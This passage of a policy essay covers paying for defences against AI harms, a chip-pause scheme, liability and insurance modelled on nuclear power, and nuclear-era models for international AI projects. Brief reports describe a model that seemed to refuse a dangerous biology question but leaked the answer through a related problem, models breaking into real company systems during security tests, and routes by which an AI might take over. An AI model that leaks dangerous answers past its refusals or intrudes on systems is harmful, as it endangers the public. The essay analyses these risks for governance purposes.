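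Dourado's case is closer to what Buterin has in mind, because nobody planned it and the providers paid for it. They had a reason to pay, since malicious traffic harmed their own customers, but they also relied on the power to shut someone out. No one can shut out a person who copies an open vaccine recipe without helping to pay for it. The case therefore supports the open-market view only where providers know one another and can punish free riders, which excludes many of the defences on Buterin's list.

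### What the OpenAI Foundation has spent

Large donors can bypass these mechanisms and pay for defences directly. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the AI company OpenAI, has become the richest potential buyer of defences against the harms of AI. It had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that is its stake in the company. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

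The OpenAI Foundation spent little until recently. It gave $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and about $41 million in 2025, to more than 200 organisations. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and resilience to AI, without setting a time frame, and in March 2026 it promised to grant $1 billion within a year. By early December it had approved the full $1 billion but had paid out only several hundred million, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports.

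Much of the money is for things other than defence. The Foundation announced $100 million for work on Alzheimer's disease and other health research. The Insider reported that it is giving $250 million to help workers and economies adjust to AI. It is also giving $50 million to 163 community groups, which OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists. More than $125 million will pay for open scientific datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen justify that programme with the free-rider argument in *Public Data for Health* (2026).

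The resilience programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for it. That is about a fifth of the roughly $655 million in these five programmes, although later grants may have raised the share, and less than 0.1 per cent of the Foundation's assets. American law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5 per cent of their assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation under that law, but if it were, it would have to spend more than $8 billion a year.

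One resilience grant gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a non-profit that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, to cut the time from sample to usable result from fourteen days to three. If infections double every three days, an alarm raised eleven days earlier would come when there were about a thirteenth as many infections. Because the method reads all the genetic material in a sample, it can also detect an engineered virus that isn't on any list of known pathogens. The grant pays for a demonstration, and SecureBio expects protecting a whole country to cost far more.

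Public programmes for AI resilience can be much smaller. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds independent research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project had more than £27 million after OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI says its money doesn't affect which projects the institute selects, but the company supplied about a fifth of the fund.

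OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of its own for cyberdefence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The commitment covers AI tools, training and technical help, first for operators of essential services in the United States. This help may make a water utility safer, for example, but the utility will also depend more on OpenAI.

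### A large donor is also a centre of power

The Foundation lists biological defences of the kind Buterin favours, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. A central donor can pay for defences that nobody controls, and a published filter design will keep working even if the donor changes its mind. The difficulty is that a handful of people choose what to fund, and the Foundation's endowment grows when OpenAI does.

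SecureBio is an awkward case because another part of the organisation tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. SecureBio says that the grant can pay only for detection and doesn't limit what its staff may publish, and that the testing team has its own leadership and budget. There is some evidence that these safeguards work. In April 2026, while the grant was still undecided, SecureBio published a critical assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On several tests, the model had seemed to refuse a dangerous question but then revealed the answer by solving a closely related problem. Still, one critical report can't rule out that SecureBio's assessments would gradually soften over years of funding.

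Outside defences might also reduce the pressure on AI companies to make their own models safe. This effect is probably small for now, since faster detection shortens an outbreak but doesn't prevent the attack. As defences improve, though, it will be easier for a company to cite them as a reason to do less.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies non-profits, told the Associated Press that people tend to focus on the money, but that whether the company's product serves humanity matters just as much. The Foundation's board also controls the company, so its decisions about OpenAI's models could easily affect public safety more than its grants do. Writers in the anti-monopoly tradition would ask why a company's controlling shareholder should choose the public's defences when a legislature could tax the company and choose them itself.

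Buterin's mechanisms offer a partial answer. A foundation that put its money into a quadratic or deep funding pool would give up most of its say over individual grants. But it's hard to imagine thousands of small donors finding SecureBio's sequencing programme, or judging whether three days is a realistic target.

### Defence may fail, and time may be short

Some technologies may leave no good defence to fund, as Bostrom warns, and Buterin does not prove otherwise. He lists ways an AI might take over, by hacking computers, creating a plague or manipulating people, and names a field of defence against each. These fields exist, but some defences, such as DNA screening, work poorly unless nearly everybody takes part. Buterin also grants that restricting a technology can work for a while, and cites the success of nuclear non-proliferation so far.

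The criticism Buterin found most compelling is about time. Critics said in effect that d/acc would be fine given fifty years, but that AI as capable as people might be three years away, and superintelligence another three after that. On that timetable, they argued, building defences is too slow, and governments must also hold back the dangerous technology.

Events since January 2025 have strengthened this criticism. SecureBio reports that the leading models now outscore every human expert it has tested in that expert's own field. It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed within about a month that their models had broken into other companies' real systems during security tests. SecureBio has yet to show that its own early-warning system, one of the better-funded defences, can deliver results in three days.

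Buterin's first choice is legal liability for harm that AI causes. If he were convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. He thinks a year of emergency effort can be worth a hundred years of complacency. That is surely an exaggeration, but the rapid development of Covid-19 vaccines gives it some support.

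### Chips that stop without a weekly signature

To make such a pause possible, Buterin suggests putting a trusted component in every industrial AI chip. The chip would keep running only if it received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Random inspections would check that manufacturers had installed the component. Consumer devices would be exempt, and he expects the nuisance of a weekly signature to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

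The same signatures would unlock every industrial chip in the world, so the three bodies could stop all of them or none, and could not exempt a favoured company or army. Buterin contrasts this scheme with export controls, which assume that one's own side can be trusted, and with Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then make China accept limits.

Buterin's design is still centralised control, because any one of the three bodies could shut down industrial AI everywhere. If each has a 2 per cent chance in a given year of wrongly withholding its signature, because of a war, a court order or internal deadlock, the chance of a mistaken shutdown is about 6 per cent a year. Requiring only two signatures would cut this to about 0.1 per cent, but two bodies could then keep the machines running in an emergency over the third's objections.

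A government that dominated one of the three bodies could also use such a large veto for blackmail, demanding concessions every week in return for a signature. Buterin says that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until a crisis, but this may be too optimistic if investors have to account for the threat of a pause. In a real crisis, the signers might hesitate, because a pause would also stop AI systems that hundreds of millions of people use, including those that find and patch software flaws.

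The scheme removes the discretionary powers that Buterin fears most in a central authority, since nobody would license individual models, read users' messages or decide which laboratory could continue. Advocates of strong central governance might find it too blunt, because it could not stop one reckless laboratory without stopping everybody else. A military that built its own chips, or hid some from the inspectors, could also keep going while its rivals stopped.

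Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap. He expects that whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years, and his lock would not cover laptops.

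## Liability and insurance: from nuclear power to AI

Buterin would try legal liability before any lock on chips. A company that has to pay for the harm it does has a reason to prevent it, without a regulator telling it which precautions to take or deciding who may build the technology. Buterin notes that libertarian-leaning economists often support liability for this reason. But liability works only if victims can prove who harmed them and whoever harmed them can pay.

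### When the harm is bigger than the firm

Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so society would want the company to spend $50 million on a precaution that removes the risk. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 0.1 per cent of $10 billion, or $10 million, and it would not buy the precaution. It would do so only if the company were worth at least $50 billion.

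Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a party takes too little care and engages in activities it should avoid. In his example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it considers only the first $100 million of that damage.

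The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took too little care, than under strict liability, which makes it pay however careful it was. Suppose the AI company could halve the risk for $8 million. Under strict liability, this would cut its expected payment from $10 million to $5 million, so the precaution would cost more than it saved. Under a negligence rule that required the precaution, taking it would remove the whole $10 million, so the company would buy it. The $50 million precaution would be too expensive for the company under either rule. But a negligence rule requires courts to know what reasonable care is, which is difficult when the technology is new.

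The largest AI companies are worth far more than $10 billion. On paper, OpenAI could pay for a $100 billion disaster, but much of its value is expected future profit, which such a disaster might wipe out. Small companies can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, even for ordinary harm. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal advice as a classic case of this problem, because young firms with little money often provide it. Their customers often use AI because they cannot afford a lawyer, so they would struggle to sue over bad advice.

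### What compulsory insurance can fix

A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might do has little reason to insure against it. In another of Shavell's examples, a person with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of damage. If they bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne themselves. So a government that wants such parties insured may have to make insurance compulsory.

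If the AI company had to carry $100 billion of cover at a fair price, its premium would be $100 million without the $50 million precaution and nothing with it, so it would take the precaution. But this works only if the insurer can see whether the company has done so. If not, the insurer charges the same either way, and the company has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, when it risked its own $10 billion. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell thinks insurers can check equipment fairly easily but often cannot check behaviour, such as how well a utility trains its operators.

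A government can instead require firms to hold minimum assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this may keep out firms that ought to be allowed to operate. A chemical plant might have an expected loss of $100,000 and a worst case of several million. Its owner could be willing to pay for the expected loss without having millions in assets.

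### How American reactor owners share the bill

Congress faced this problem when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much reactor owners can owe the public after an accident and requires them to hold cover up to that limit. The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and apply to each accident at a large reactor.

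| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The reactor owner takes on all the liability, even if a supplier caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, it must give up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that it was careless. Owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so a full payout would take more than six years.

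The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. That was well within the first layer, and no American accident has drawn on the pool. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

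### What the cap is worth

Reactor owners do not have to buy insurance for damage above the cap, which amounts to a subsidy even if no large accident happens. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated its value from what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and from an official estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They put it at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) replied that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten, which would put it at about $2 million to $5 million after 1988.

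Anthony Heyes later rejected both results, including his own. In the magazine Regulation (2002), he explained that the method assumes insurers know the true risk, when nobody does. He guessed that the subsidy could be between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. His doubts about the method are more convincing than this guess, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so $22 million spread over that output is only about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

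The nuclear industry says nobody would build new American reactors without the liability cap. Heyes replies that even if this is true, it doesn't justify the subsidy, because someone still has to show that the reactors are worth having. He accepts that protecting an infant industry made sense in the 1950s, but Congress has now extended the Act to the end of 2065.

The cap also weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. If one reactor did $90 billion of damage, its owner would pay at most $166 million into the pool, less than 0.2 per cent of the damage. The owner would also lose its reactor and its reputation, and those losses may well matter more. Still, Heyes concludes that the cap leaves most of the job of preventing a catastrophe to government inspectors, and he doubts they will do it well.

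### Why reactor owners inspect one another

The pool gives each owner a stake in everybody else's safety. Suppose each of the 95 reactors has a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that uses up the whole pool. The owner of one reactor would then pay an average of about $1.6 million a year, nearly all of it for accidents at other people's plants. Making their own reactor perfectly safe would reduce this by only about $17,000. Halving the risk at every plant would save them nearly $800,000, so they have a good reason to want inspections everywhere.

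Nuclear plant owners set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) describes how it works. INPO's inspectors review a plant's staff, equipment and management, then brief the owner's chief executive in person. Once a year, INPO's president shows all the chief executives how their plants rank, from one (best) to five. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment". INPO at first circulated its reports throughout the industry, but its staff toned down their criticism because owners feared the consequences. It now gives each report only to the plant's owner, which has made the criticism franker but also keeps it from the public.

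INPO used pressure from within the industry to bring about reforms at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. Successive inspections had found that managers were not enforcing standards, and a stern letter to the chief executive and a private meeting had changed little. INPO then formed an industry panel, which criticised the company's leaders so harshly that the company's board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors carried out the reforms.

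Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, claims that owners created INPO because they realised that the Act had made them one another's insurers. Taylor and Wolak say the reason was that another accident could have shut down the whole industry. One chief executive said at the time that each owner was "a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak's explanation fits the history better, because the pool had existed for four years without leading to anything like INPO. In 1979 the pool could charge only $5 million per reactor after an accident, and losing the right to run a reactor would have cost far more.

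Insurance probably did more to keep reactor owners in INPO than to create it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires owners to insure each site for at least $1.06 billion of clean-up costs, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the owners run together, offers this cover. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) notes that the mutual's members must belong to INPO. An owner that left INPO would therefore have trouble keeping its reactors open.

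American reactors performed much better after 1979. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer, and output rose from less than half of the maximum in the early 1970s to 91 per cent in 2010. INPO contributed to this improvement, but so did mergers, changes in government oversight and payment schemes that rewarded output. Taylor and Wolak warn that owners who sell power on open markets may be tempted to keep a reactor running when its safety is in doubt if prices spike.

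### Users, deployers and developers

A reactor has an obvious owner, but harm from AI can involve the developer that trained the model, the deployer that offers it as a service and the user who gives it instructions. Buterin would prefer users to be liable, since they decide what the AI does. He thinks this would encourage companies to build tools that people direct closely, and would give developers less reason to keep their models closed or spy on their customers. Some users are anonymous or have no money, but he points out that a developer's average customer has something to lose and will want a product that does not get them sued.

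Buterin accepts that this is not enough, and that somebody with money must have a reason to take care. Deployers and developers are easy to find and can make a model safer. His general principle is that people who keep control over what they build should have to use some of that control for the public's benefit. This may encourage developers to release a model's weights to avoid responsibility for it, but Buterin thinks the problem is manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed.

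Courts may also put too much of the blame on people who cannot pay. In an experiment with mock jurors, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found that some of the blame shifted to the AI's user. Suppose a jury assigns 60 per cent of a $1 million loss to a user who has $50,000 and 40 per cent to a large deployer. If each pays only its own share, the victim gets $450,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $1 million from the deployer. The study favours this rule for generative AI, and found that jurors were unlikely to invent fault by an innocent deployer just to get the victim paid. It notes that the rule could slow small companies.

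Proving fault is difficult when nobody can explain why a model did what it did. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) suggests that courts could use strict liability for AI, as they already do for manufacturing defects. Victims would then not have to show that the developer was careless, but they would still have to show that the AI caused the harm. Proving causation is fairly easy if a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, but very hard if an attacker used several models, along with ordinary software, to break into a hospital.

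Buterin also suggests holding owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment, for example by hacking it, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Investigators might find it easier to identify the hijacked machines than the model behind the attack. The rule would also give companies a reason to protect outsiders. The firm in the software example would more than triple its security spending if it had to pay for everybody's losses. But many owners of badly protected machines are small businesses and public hospitals, which could not pay the damages from a catastrophe. The rule might also seem unfair to an owner who took every reasonable precaution, so a duty of care might work better than strict liability.

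### Europe's product rules and the suits against OpenAI

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with the problem of proof. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

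Europe still has a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product do not have to prove that its maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but a business that loses money because of an AI agent's mistake has to rely on its contract or on national law. Free and open-source software supplied non-commercially is exempt, though a company that builds it into a product is responsible for that product.

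In the United States, individuals and states are suing AI companies under existing law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted in suicide or violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

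OpenAI can afford damages on this scale, so the judgment-proof problem hardly arises. Proving causation is a problem, though, because a suicide usually has several causes. The states' claim that OpenAI misled the public may be easier to prove, since it depends largely on what the company said and knew. These cases could therefore improve protection against common harms while doing little about rare disasters.

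### Making small accidents pay for large ones

In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it did.

The AI company worth $10 billion in the earlier example would never pay $90 million of the $100 million of expected harm, because it would be bankrupt. Suppose the same fault also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $10 million accident first. If a court then added $900 million in punitive damages for the risk of the larger harm, the company would expect to pay $90 million in punitive damages and $1 million in compensation for the small accident, on top of its original $10 million. It would now be willing to spend $50 million to remove the fault, and it could pay the damages if the small accident happened.

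The calculation requires a court to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. It also fails if the catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first. American law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary compensation will rarely be constitutional, and here they are 90 times as high. Legislators would probably have to create a separate penalty for the risk.

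### What insurers will cover

Insurers already carry a good deal of AI risk that they haven't priced. A professional liability policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay when a firm's AI agent makes a costly mistake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent coverage. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. But in another survey, only one business in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

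Some insurers now exclude AI from their cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm from generative AI. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer cover for chatbot errors through Lloyd's. Trout and colleagues find the new policies inconsistent, but think that cover worth billions of dollars per customer is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers.

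Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe the harm from AI-enabled fraud and scams is. Loss data would also go out of date quickly, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. Trout and colleagues suggest basing prices on tests of each system instead, much as cyber insurers can use trial break-ins.

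Insurers can cover a risk even when data is missing. Nuclear insurers had almost no accidents to learn from either. In 2025 they charged about $1.1 million a year to cover a site with one reactor for $500 million. That premium would equal the expected payout if a site used up its full cover once in about 450 years, and no site ever has. Nuclear insurers could start without good data because they kept the limit low and charged extra for the uncertainty.

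Losses that arrive together are a bigger problem. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the customers instead rely on the same AI model, and it has a 1 per cent chance per year of failing and causing each of them that loss, the average payout is the same, but one year in a hundred the insurer owes $1 billion. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments. They advise insurers to exclude failures by these suppliers for now, which would leave customers without cover for a failure that might affect all of them at once.

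### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Trout's 2024 proposal for the worst cases closely follows the Price-Anderson Act. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The law would cap their liability and make insurance compulsory. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

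Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that badly designed compulsory insurance can do harm. Competing insurers may underprice the risk to win customers, and have little reason to fund safety research that their rivals can use. He would therefore limit the requirement to catastrophes and encourage the few large developers to form a single mutual insurer. The rules would stop a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, because the developer would still bear the risk.

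Such a mutual would have very few members. If five developers wanted a pool as large as the one behind American reactors, each would have to promise about $3 billion, compared with $158 million per reactor. A $200 billion pool would require $40 billion from each. Inspection would also be harder. Most utilities had regional monopolies in 1979 and lost little by letting each other's engineers in, but AI developers compete directly and guard their methods. They may also be less afraid of being shut down together. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks police one another less than reactor owners do because society can replace nuclear power but can't do without finance. AI developers may likewise expect to be kept running if enough of the economy depends on them.

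A mutual would also give its members a lot of power. A new developer would need cover from an insurer that its rivals owned, and those rivals could set standards that suited themselves. Advocates of open markets and anti-monopoly writers would both object. A public regulator could require the mutual to accept any developer that met a published standard, but it would then need enough expertise to judge the standard.

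It is also unclear which events would count as AI incidents. A reactor accident releases radiation that inspectors can measure, but an AI might contribute to a bank run or an epidemic in ways that experts dispute for years. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over how to define an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind needs. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

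Compulsory insurance would also miss some of the people most likely to cause serious harm. A court can hold the original developer of an open-weight model responsible, but it may not be able to find the person who removed the model's safeguards, or collect damages from a developer in another country. Buterin thinks a military is the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt their own forces and the companies that work closely with them.

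Price-Anderson already does something similar for companies that run the US Department of Energy's nuclear facilities. The department can cover their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, so taxpayers would pay the victims. The government tries to keep these contractors careful with fines, and with criminal penalties for employees and directors who knowingly break safety rules.

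## Atomic energy and the proposals for a single AI project

In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a monopoly over atomic energy, and until 1954 no American company could legally own a nuclear reactor. Also in 1946, American officials proposed that an international body own every dangerous part of the technology worldwide. The plan failed, but some of its ideas survived in later nuclear controls, and people who want a single national or international project to build advanced AI still draw on this history.

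### Why inspection seemed too weak

Early in 1946 the State Department asked a small board of consultants how the world could keep atomic energy peaceful. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the board, and its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs. They advised a committee under Dean Acheson, and the board's findings became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

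The consultants' main difficulty was that a reactor that generates power also makes plutonium, which can be used in bombs. They concluded that no system of inspection would give reasonable security if countries ran their own reactors and merely promised not to make weapons. Measurement error alone makes inspection hard. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, inspectors cannot be sure whether 10 kilograms is missing, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six.

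*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed transferring the dangerous atomic activities from countries to an Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material and do any research on explosives. Countries would keep other research and the safer kinds of reactor, subject to the Authority's licences and rules.

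Cheating would be much easier to recognise if only the Authority could mine uranium. Any other mine would then be a violation, a "red light" that needed no evidence of intent. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would have to establish where the ore was going. The consultants also wanted the Authority to run reactors and do research. They thought a body that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise new dangers, and would struggle to recruit good scientists.

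### What Baruch changed, and why Moscow refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but added punishments for violators, and insisted that no country should be able to veto these punishments in the Security Council. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and destroy its existing ones once the Authority was in place.

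Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out a system of control, and the veto would stay. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors and trust the only country with bombs to give them up. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anybody could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

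On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A newspaper report from that day, *1946* (Kihss, 1946), called this a historic agreement. But the vote also showed Moscow that it could expect to be outvoted in an Authority without vetoes. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *international control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

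Baruch took some of the blame at the time. Time's *atomic age the inflexibles* complained that he treated any suggested change as an outrage and gave Gromyko three days to agree. It also pointed out that a country willing to break the treaty would probably refuse to accept punishment. The veto over punishments seems a poor thing to have fought over, because punishing a great power would have meant war under any voting rules.

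A more flexible negotiator would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from Stalin's files showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. One of his scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any checks. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up and that he expected Truman to keep his bombs as well.

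The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Two of Truman's scientific advisers had estimated in 1945 that a Soviet bomb would take three to four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project to build the American bomb, had guessed 20 years. Spies helped the Soviet scientists, but the country still had to find uranium and build the plants.

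### State monopolies and a bargain over inspections

Without an international owner, each nuclear power's government kept control itself. The American law of 1946 created a civilian commission that owned all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. It also banned exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that safeguards existed. This cut off Britain, a wartime partner, which tested its own bomb in 1952.

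President Eisenhower changed course in December 1953 by offering to share civilian nuclear technology. Congress let private companies own reactors the following year, and governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Countries could get reactors, fuel and training if they accepted its inspections. Lilienthal's consultants had judged a similar arrangement unsafe, and India proved them partly right in 1974 when it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

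The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made the bargain nearly universal. It recognised five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. All other members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return they got access to civilian technology, and the five promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

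In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was only one cause, since American protection also gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to build bombs of their own. Physical facts also made the controls much easier to enforce. In the 1940s rich uranium deposits seemed rare, and the plants that separated bomb-grade uranium were huge and used enormous amounts of power.

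The consultants had warned that the size of these plants was "not a law of nature", and gas centrifuges later did the same job in much smaller buildings with far less electricity. Pakistan used centrifuges to make its bomb material, and Iran kept a centrifuge plant secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Uranium also turned out to be more common than people had thought.

The treaty did far more to limit how many countries had the bomb than to restrain the countries that already had it. In the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 warheads between them.

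### Three models for a single AI project

In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop advanced AI. A few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes both and thinks such language is misdirecting policy. In the fullest version of such a project, the US government would pool the leading companies' chips and researchers and decide who may use the results.

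In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared a national project of this kind with three alternatives. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development.

| Course | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
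| Private development, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage one another | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour the halt, though they admit it would be difficult to carry out and would delay AI's benefits. They rate a national project above private development only for preventing misuse.

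Other proposals are modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have funded jointly since 1954. CERN's founding treaty excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. These rules suit basic research, but a CERN for frontier AI would have to either give up open publication or accept that anyone could copy its most dangerous results.

Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, is a less familiar model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells its history and proposes it as a model for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all intellectual work. The United States could have built the satellite system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and did not want AT&T, the American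 telephone monopoly, to own the system.

In 1964 the United States signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent, and new members could never push its share below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent on top of the US share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. If members had not agreed after 60 days, a further 8.5 per cent was enough to decide matters such as budgets and launches.

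Intelsat reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. New terms in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001. Its history shows that a country with a large technical lead may choose to share control when it wants something from its partners. But armed forces had their own satellites, so no member had to share a weapon.

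Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* turns the model into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. Private companies would do the work under contract. Each founder could shut down the project's data centres and would hold one part of each AI model's encrypted parameters.

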